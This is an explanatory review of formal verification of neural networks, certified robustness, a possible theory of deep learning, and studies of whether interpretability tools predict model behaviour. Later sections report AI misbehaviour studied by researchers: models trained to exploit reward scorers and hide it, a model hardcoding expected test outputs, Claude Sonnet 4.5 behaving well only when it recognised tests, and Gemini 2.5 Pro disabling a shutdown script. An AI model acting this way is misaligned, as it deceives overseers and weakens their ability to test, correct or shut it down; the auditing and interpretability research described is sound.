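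An engineer who didn't know the theory could discover the failure at 100 nanometres by comparing calculated and measured flow in narrower and narrower channels. But these trials would give no reason to expect the same failure in a channel a hundred times wider at a hundredth of normal pressure. At that pressure the mean free path is a hundred times longer, 6.8 micrometres, so Kn in a 10-micrometre channel is again about 0.7. An engineer who knows from the theory that the failure depends on Kn can calculate the limit for widths and pressures that nobody has tried. The exact cut-off of 0.001 is still a convention, since it depends on how much error the purpose allows.

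Nobody has found a number like this for neural networks. But researchers can prove things about particular networks, and some expect a general theory of how networks learn.

### Checking every input in a region

If developers search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail, and find none, this doesn't prove that none exist. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger searches later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

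A verifier is a program that tries to settle the question for a whole region of inputs at once. In the formulation that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives, f is the network, X is a set of inputs, such as all the pictures that differ only slightly from a given one, and S is a set of unacceptable outputs, such as wrong labels. The verifier tries to prove that

f(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

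A tiny invented network shows how this is possible when X contains infinitely many inputs. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The developers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A simple verifier calculates the range of each neuron separately. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the verifier can only bound the sum by 2, and the proof fails. No input makes both neurons equal to 1, but the separate ranges don't include this information.

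The verifier can then split the region in two. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is 0 and the second is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the first is at most 1 and the second is 0. So the output is at most 1 in both halves, which completes the proof. The best current verifiers also calculate bounds and split the region, but with more sophisticated methods for calculating the bounds.

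A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time. The simple method of separate ranges is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes fails to prove a true property. Complete verification can take impractically long, because a large network may need an enormous number of splits. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

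### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition tracks the progress of these methods. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A year later there were 13 programs and 30 sets. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (mostly weights) to 138 million, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives some results for the winning program, α,β-CROWN, which settles a problem either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it.

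| What the network does | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls a simulated drone | 275 | The flight remains stable | 80 of 80 |
| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten rules for specified situations | 186 of 186 |
| Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | For example, small changes in the sensor readings hardly change the prediction | 62 of 62 |
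| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of physical limits stay within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged | 160 of 200 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's size, the width of the region, and how the developers trained the network. In one set of problems that used image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of the 60 problems. This training also lowers accuracy. One of these classifiers labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly when its developers aimed for guarantees against changes of 2 steps on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, but only 57.2% when they aimed for 8 steps.

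The largest network, with 138 million parameters, is an image classifier from the 2010s. One set of problems used two transformers that classify pictures. Their developers had shrunk them to fewer than 80,000 parameters each to make verification feasible, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) also points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of length ten. A proof is feasible only if the set of texts has some structure that the verifier can exploit, such as a simple grammar that they all follow.

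Some researchers prove more modest results about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 small, under small changes to five sample inputs. The guarantee extends beyond the exact inputs studied, but it does not cover what the model writes.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the offending input. A reported proof is harder to check, so the organisers include problems with known answers and others with violations that are hard to find. In 2026, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, gave none. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verifiers assume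 exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a network may not behave as proved when an output is very close to the limit. They hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the limit on size by changing the model. Take any classifier f, such as a large network for labelling photographs. To classify a picture x, add random noise to many copies of it, run f on each copy, and return the most common label. The result is a new, smoothed classifier g. Formally, g(x) is the class c that maximises the probability of

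f(x + e) = c,

where e is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each value in the picture.

Suppose f gives the leading label with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps this label for every change to the picture smaller than the certified radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of a change to a picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, which run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

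The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. Moving the picture also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and some of them may cross into a region where f gives a different label. Cohen and colleagues show that the label is easiest to overturn when the boundary of this region is flat and at right angles to the change. A change of size s then reduces the probability of the leading label to

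Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

In the example, a change of size 1 reduces it from 0.99 to about 0.63, so the label stays the same. A change of size 1.16 reduces it to one half, and a larger change may produce a different label. The theorem assumes nothing else about f, so it applies to a network of any size or design.

This method combines behavioural probing with a theorem. The developers look only at outputs for randomly chosen inputs, and the theorem extends the result to infinitely many inputs they did not try. Because they can only estimate p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability, but they can make the risk of error as small as they like by taking more samples. The guarantee also covers only g, so the original network f may still fail after a change far smaller than R.

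Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the test photographs, and on 49% it was right and provably stayed right for changes up to 0.5. For changes up to 3.0 they needed σ = 1, and the classifier was then right on 44% and provably stayed right on 12%. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the largest radius that anyone can certify in practice at about 4σ, because no finite sample can show that p is exactly 1. A larger radius therefore requires more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise.

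A radius of 1.16 also allows only small changes to a photograph. A change of size 1 can turn one value from black to full brightness, or alter a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size contains 150,528 values, and brightening all of them by ten steps, as a slightly longer exposure might, is a change of about 15. The guarantee therefore does not cover the brightened photograph, although most people would hardly notice the difference.

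### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

These guarantees for pictures concern small regions around particular inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a mechanistic explanation of a network to prove how accurate it is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, such sequences. A computer can try them all, and on average the networks got 99.92% of them right.

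The researchers then worked out how the networks do the task. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, roughly 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Such an explanation saves work because many sequences need no separate check. For example, the right answer for 12, 30, 50, 20 is 50. The head takes a weighted average of the numbers it reads, so a sequence with both 12 and 30 cannot be harder for the network than the hardest of the simpler sequences that contain only one of them, such as 12, 12, 50, 20 or 30, 30, 50, 20. If the network gets all the simpler sequences right, it must also get this one right. The proof then only has to cover sequences of at most three different numbers.

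| Proof strategy | Calculations needed | Accuracy that it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is only approximately true, and the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values possible, instead of to zero or their average. The shorter proofs guaranteed less about the networks, but the networks' actual accuracy was unchanged.

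A better explanation makes the guarantee stronger without lengthening the proof. The shortest proof in the table uses knowledge of which parts of the network barely vary to treat their average separately from the small remainder. Without this step, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%. Across the networks, guarantees tended to be stronger where the simple account of attention was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, since a good explanation should yield a short proof and a strong guarantee. This test is stricter than most interventions because the explanation has to account for every input, not just the prompts the researchers selected.

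The table also shows that one can prove something about a network without understanding it. Trying every sequence gives the strongest guarantee and requires no insight. Unlike someone who knew the mechanism, someone with only that proof could not predict what would happen if the head copied a different number.

It is unclear whether the method will work for large networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, each error was small. But they did not know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case, in which they all added up, and the guarantee became worthless. For example, if a hundred independent errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 10, but in the worst case it is 100. A deep network has many more steps at which this can happen, and there may be no short explanation of why its errors cancel out. Gross and colleagues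 suggest estimating the typical case instead, but such estimates would not prove a minimum accuracy.

### Whether the guarantee matches the use

A model's domain of validity depends on how close its output f(x) comes to y(x), the true value in the target. If the task is to find the largest of four numbers, y is a mathematical function, so a proof can fully establish how close f comes to it. There is no formula for which photographs show a cat or how long a drive will take. For tasks like these, a proof about f must replace y with something that can be defined mathematically, and whether the replacement is good enough is an empirical question.

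For photographs, the usual replacement is a requirement that the label stay the same when the pixels change slightly. This is reasonable if the original label was right, but a wrong label can be just as stable. The region of altered inputs that a proof covers may also be very small. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set concerns networks that recognise traffic signs, with regions built around German photographs. On the kinds of sign that the collections share, one of these networks was right on 96% of German test pictures, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones. Its developers learned about the drop by testing it on the foreign pictures, and a proof about slightly altered German photographs could not have revealed it.

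The drone in the competition is also a stand-in for a real one. To keep the mathematics simple, the developers trained a second small network to imitate how a drone moves, and the verifier proves that the controller keeps this imitation stable. A real drone might still crash if the imitation is poor. The power grid problems have a similar weakness, since their designers acknowledge that the variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

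A proof about a language classifier may not cover the sentences people actually write. In one set of verification problems, a small classifier should recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded a sentence in several ways, converted all the versions, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier then proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, and a user may well phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. Finding out how often users' questions fall outside the box requires collecting real ones.

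Such proofs are still useful. If an aircraft's sensors work and it is in one of the specified situations, a proof rules out forbidden advice, even if only a rare combination of inputs would trigger it. No feasible number of test flights could do that. But testers have to find out how often aircraft get into situations the proof does not cover.

### Will there be a theory of deep learning?

Each of these proofs covers one trained network, so retraining the network would require a new proof. A theory could apply to many networks, as the Knudsen number applies to many gases and channels. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training proceeds and what it produces, mostly through averages over many weights or examples. It would predict what typically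 happens rather than guarantee a bound on the worst case. One of their seven aims for the theory is to make explicit where it breaks down, as theories in physics do.

They point to five kinds of progress: simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, the behaviour of networks as they become infinitely large, simple laws found by experiment, an understanding of training settings, and similarities between networks trained in different ways.

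One of the experimental laws shows what such a theory can achieve. Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. Imagine a single weight w whose loss is ½aw², where a measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is aw, so one step changes the weight from w to

w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w.

If the curvature a is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the factor 1 − ηa is below −1, and the weight swings back and forth in ever larger steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. Real networks have millions of weights, but when researchers train them on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. The simple calculation gives the right number, but suggests that training should then break down. A fuller theory explains that training continues because the swings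 push the network towards regions where the loss curves less. Researchers still can't explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

Other theoretical results have similarly clear limits. If a network's layers become infinitely wide in one particular way, mathematicians can predict its training exactly, but its internal features hardly change during training, unlike those of most useful networks. Studying a different way of widening the layers led to a practical method for finding a good learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a much larger one. Simon and colleagues admit that the mathematics does not yet fully explain why this works so well at realistic sizes. It is also well established that the loss on new data falls as a power of network size, amount of data and computation, but nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in advance.

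Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that researchers have sought a theory for decades without success. They argue that large, successful networks are recent and unusually easy to experiment on, since anyone with access can record every weight and activation. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than hidden information. Lenhard's "complexity barrier" describes this situation, in which people know the rules but cannot work out the consequences. Good measurements make regularities easier to find, but they don't guarantee that simple ones exist for everything users care about.

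Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly work out the theory. They also argued that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems, whoever discovers it.

The objection that the theory operates at the wrong level is harder to answer. Simon and colleagues compare the theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology, and they accept that all three are necessary. Someone deciding whether to trust a network's answer needs information about that particular answer, but an accurate prediction of the average loss doesn't identify the inputs the network gets wrong. For example, the taxi network that planned routes through Manhattan had a low error rate overall but often failed on long trips with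 detours.

Critics also say that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues think it needs both, and list the structure of natural data among the open problems. An engineer can calculate the Knudsen number from two lengths, but to calculate in advance where a photograph classifier will fail, developers would need an equally definite description of how photographs differ from one another.

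## Does looking inside a model improve predictions of what it will do?

Someone who can read and change a network's activations has more information than someone who sees only its answers. This doesn't guarantee better predictions, because the extra information may be irrelevant to the next answer, or the earlier answers may already have revealed it. To measure how much the access helps, researchers usually plant something in a model, such as a hidden goal or rule, so that they know what there is to find. They then compare investigators who have access to the model's internals with investigators who don't.

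### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then held an auditing game, in which four teams tried to find this planted objective without being told what it was. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, whereas the fourth could only exchange messages with it. Access evidently helped, but we can't tell from the game whether the internals or the training data made the difference, and with only four teams, skill may have mattered too.

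People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start each run with no memory of earlier ones. They gave it 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The agent could always converse with the model, and in most runs it had one more tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

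With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. In text completion, the model continues a piece of text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the model's reply. None of these tools helped when the agent had to think of the inputs itself. With scaffolding, in which a second AI model generated many varied inputs for the agent, success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

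The five white-box tools, which read or steer activations, helped with only some models. The researchers had planted each behaviour by training the model either on documents that describe it or on conversations that display it. They then trained the model not to confess to the behaviour, using either good replies alone or good and bad replies together.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Average change in success with white-box tools, compared with conversation alone |
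|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good replies only | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Good replies only | +0.9 |
| Documents | Good and bad replies | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Good and bad replies | −3.8 |

The success of scaffolded text completion also depended on how the model was trained. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because their continuations resembled those documents. On models trained on conversations and both kinds of reply, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points. Developers of a new model don't know which of these cases its unwanted behaviour would resemble, so the overall averages are a poor guide to choosing a tool.

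A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Here it found features related to the input and output of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

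### Predicting decisions from ten examples

An investigator who converses freely may succeed or fail because of the questions it happens to ask. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed this source of variation by giving every investigator the same evidence. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each input lists ten facts, and each model follows a planted rule that depends on one to four of them. A rule might be to violate the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

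The investigator is given the model's decisions in ten randomly chosen cases and has to predict its decisions in 90 more. Two language models act as the investigator. GPT-5.1 writes a likely rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to the new cases. In most conditions, GPT-5.1 also receives the output of one tool, calculated on the same ten cases.

The researchers also controlled how well the models explain themselves. They trained 240 models to give the true reasons for their decisions and 240 to give false reasons, which mention only facts that the rule ignores. The other 240 were not trained to give reasons. An investigator can get a model's reasons by making it continue from "yes, because" or "no, because".

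This design deals with what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If an investigator with a white-box tool predicts a model's decisions better than one who has only a list of past decisions, the tool may not have revealed anything hidden in the network, because the investigator might have learned the same thing by asking the model.

They also state the problem mathematically. Let D be the observed decisions, V the model's explanation, W the output of the white-box tool, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc\*(D, V) is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses D, V and X, and Acc\*(D, V, W) is the accuracy of the best one that uses W as well. Then

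0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the explanation states the rule exactly, anyone can work out the decision from V and X, so the information is zero and no tool can improve on the explanation. If the explanation is missing or false, a tool may help even if it reveals little. For a gain of five percentage points, the bound requires only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 natural units of information per decision, or about 0.007 bits.

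The theorem is about ideal predictors. A real investigator may not make full use of the ten cases, and a tool could then help just by making the same information easier to see. So a measured gain doesn't prove that the tool provided new information.

Zhong and colleagues compared several kinds of tool. Gradients measure how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the model's preference for yes over no. Relevance patching, a related method, traces the decision back through the layers to each fact. The logit lens converts intermediate states into words, as if they were the network's final state. Circuit tracing maps how features inside the network influence one another. The table gives the average share of new decisions that the investigator predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

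| What the investigator had besides the ten cases | Models without training in giving reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
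| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's reasons were missing or false, the investigator did roughly three to five points better with the two gradient-based methods than with the ten cases alone. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. When the model gave true reasons, relevance patching improved the investigator's score by 6.4 points over the ten cases alone, but reading the reasons improved it by 8.8. The stated reasons are therefore a confounder, and the gain from relevance patching alone isn't clear evidence of a success for interpretability.

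To find out why the tools differed, the researchers examined how each scored the facts in the car-buying models. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it. This reflects the known difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses.

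Relevance patching helped more with identifying the relevant facts than with predicting decisions. For models that weren't trained to give reasons, it raised the score for naming the right facts from 62% to 78%. But an investigator who knows that the risk estimate matters still has to work out whether the threshold is 50 or 70. For rules with four facts, the investigator predicted only 61% of decisions correctly with relevance patching, compared with 57% without any tool.

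Much of the gain may have been available without looking inside the models. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program designed around the fact that the rule was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. It generated random trees, kept those that fitted the ten cases and used their most common answer for each new case. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% for the three groups of models, about as well as plain gradients. The program had an advantage over GPT-5.1 because the type of rule was built in, but its score shows that the ten cases contained information GPT-5.1 hadn't used.

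The investigator also couldn't choose the cases. With that choice, an investigator could switch logging on while keeping the other nine facts the same, and would soon know whether logging mattered. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting investigators choose their cases as a next step. Their results so far measure how much looking inside the model adds to passive observation, and it might add less to well-planned behavioural tests.

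### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes and oddities that no one had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, it described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When an AI agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

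The researchers collected many experiments of this kind and turned them into a prediction task. A predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read activations. Two of them describe activations in ordinary language, and the third is a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. The researchers got the same result with predictors from OpenAI and Google. They also had another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, adjust the instructions and settings overnight, but the predictions didn't improve. This makes it less likely that the tools failed because the predictors used them poorly.

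The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never the link between them. One of the natural-language tools stated this link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest why similar tools had done better in auditing games. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces of the planted behaviour in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. But "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations gave the predictor no new information.

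The predictor could read activations but not change them. Editing the prompt would have revealed the answer, and patching activations would have come close to revealing it. The results therefore don't measure how useful patching is. In practice, nobody needs a tool for this task, because it is easier to edit the prompt and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues use this task as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check so directly, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so.

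In another experiment, each model was trained on the results of these edits to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour. The trained models predicted about as well as Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. A different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well, so the improvement apparently came from the record of manipulations rather than from a model's special access to its own workings.

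### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result on a different question. They wanted to predict whether a model's answer is correct on an input unlike those researchers have already checked it on. Their methods rely on earlier research that had at least partly identified how language models do the task.

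The task with Mary and John shows how the first method, counterfactual simulation, works. To complete "John gave a bottle of milk to", the network has to determine whether the name that isn't repeated came first or second. Suppose the researchers know where it stores this. In the new sentence the right answer is Mary, who came first. They copy the stored value into a run on a sentence that the network has already completed correctly, about Anna and Paul, in which Anna gives something away and the right answer is Paul. If the copied value really means "first", the network should now answer Anna. They repeat this interchange intervention with k different sentences and calculate

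score = (number of runs with the expected answer) / k.

If nine of ten runs give the expected answer, the score is 0.9. A high score suggests the network processed the new sentence in its usual way, so its answer is probably right.

The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a probe to tell from the same activations whether the stored value is "first" or "second". For a new sentence, the score is the probability of the more likely value:

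score = maximum of P(v | activations) over the possible values v.

A probability of 0.98 suggests a normal state and a correct answer, while 0.55 means the state lies between the usual ones, so something may have gone wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the words of its own answer. The other was a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, using activations chosen without regard to any mechanism, such as those at the last word of the prompt. They tested Meta's Llama-3-8B on five tasks, each with two kinds of unfamiliar input, and the table shows one kind for each task. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

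| Task | What changed in the unfamiliar inputs | Model's accuracy before and after the change | Best confidence score | Probe at the last word | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a price lies between two limits | Currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Name the recipient, as with Mary and John | Language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |
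| Recall facts | Worked examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Added distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Follow an instruction to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter | Wording of the prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests on unfamiliar inputs, and it improved the average score by 13.84% over the earlier methods. It did not lead as consistently on familiar inputs, where the probe at the last word scored higher for the prices (0.96 against 0.91) and the model's confidence scored higher for the exam questions (0.81 against 0.79). Value probing was much less dependable than counterfactual simulation.

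Huang and colleagues conclude that only features that a network uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour, but that not all of these features do. Some values in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the network computes them easily even when its answer is wrong.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a useful predictor of a model's behavior has to be a cause of it. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could succeed either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two methods give different answers only on strings like "))((", which a counting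 network accepts and a nesting network rejects.

In some networks, attention heads picked out the places where the nesting fails, even on familiar strings. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings too. Yet when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some kinds had been working against the rule. The presence of these heads helped predict the outcome but didn't cause it.

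The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of networks trained on the same task to find which patterns go with which rule. Developers with one large language model can't make that comparison. For them, knowing which features produce the answer may be a safer guide than a correlation, which could hold on familiar inputs but disappear on unfamiliar ones.

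### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably what the investigators knew at the start. Huang and colleagues knew which values the network had to compute and could look for them. The investigators in *AuditBench* and *Pando* had to discover what mattered, and so did the predictors with access to activations. The results on exam questions support this explanation. The questions range from law to algebra, so researchers know little about a mechanism common to them all. Counterfactual simulation predicted only slightly better than the model's confidence on these questions.

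The studies also set different tasks. Counterfactual simulation requires running the network on the new input, and it estimates whether the network's answer is correct. It could warn a user that an answer may be wrong, but it can't predict what the answer will be. In *Pando*, the investigator had to predict the model's decisions on new cases without running the model on them.

Some of the advantage Huang and colleagues report may also come from weak baselines. They did not compare their methods with a second language model that reads the question and checks the answer, although any capable model can tell whether 12 lies between 8 and 15. That comparison might well have reduced the lead on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Without it, their results don't rule out the elicitation confounder.

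The kind of access matters too. Gradients and counterfactual simulation both concern what would happen if something changed, whereas most of the unsuccessful tools only read the model's state. But changing a network doesn't always help. In *AuditBench*, steering the models towards honesty reduced the agent's success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent followed false leads.

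All the models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Larger models may have more complicated mechanisms, but researchers may have better tools by the time they study those models closely. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would require investigators to find a mechanism themselves before using it in counterfactual simulation, and would count the effort of finding it.

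### Useful predictions or complete understanding?

Results like these have divided researchers over what interpretability should aim for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses a practical problem, finds a measurable task to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. The task can be a test of understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. Nanda (2025) argued for the same approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

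The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, and researchers measured progress mainly by how accurately the features reproduced a network's activations. That was little help in learning what the method was good for. The team had expected classifiers built on the features to work better on out-of-distribution inputs, but found in testing that this was mostly wrong. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody has thought to look for.

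The main example in favour of the pragmatic approach involves looking inside a model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for harmful behaviour and found none, because the model recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. When researchers steered its activations away from this recognition, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. They understood little of how the model worked, but the intervention exposed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. They also had to make sure that the steering had suppressed the recognition rather than directly causing the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind describes this as a core difficulty of such experiments.

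In another case, the simplest method, behavioural probing, was enough to explain what had looked like a wish to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

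Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. He also argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. As evidence of progress, he cites circuits with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. These circuits produce behaviours roughly as complex as completing the sentence about Mary and John, for which the original circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new networks to be easier to interpret.

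A reader who replied to Gao doubted that the goal is attainable. The reader argued that answering any question about a network with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure in it invalidates the answer, and that a large network contains more detail than anyone can take in.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a strict test of complete understanding. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy from its structure, without running it on sample inputs. ARC compares this estimate with one made by sampling, using the same amount of computation. One ten-parameter network picks out the smaller of two numbers. ARC calculated from its weights that it should make about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of trials to be as precise.

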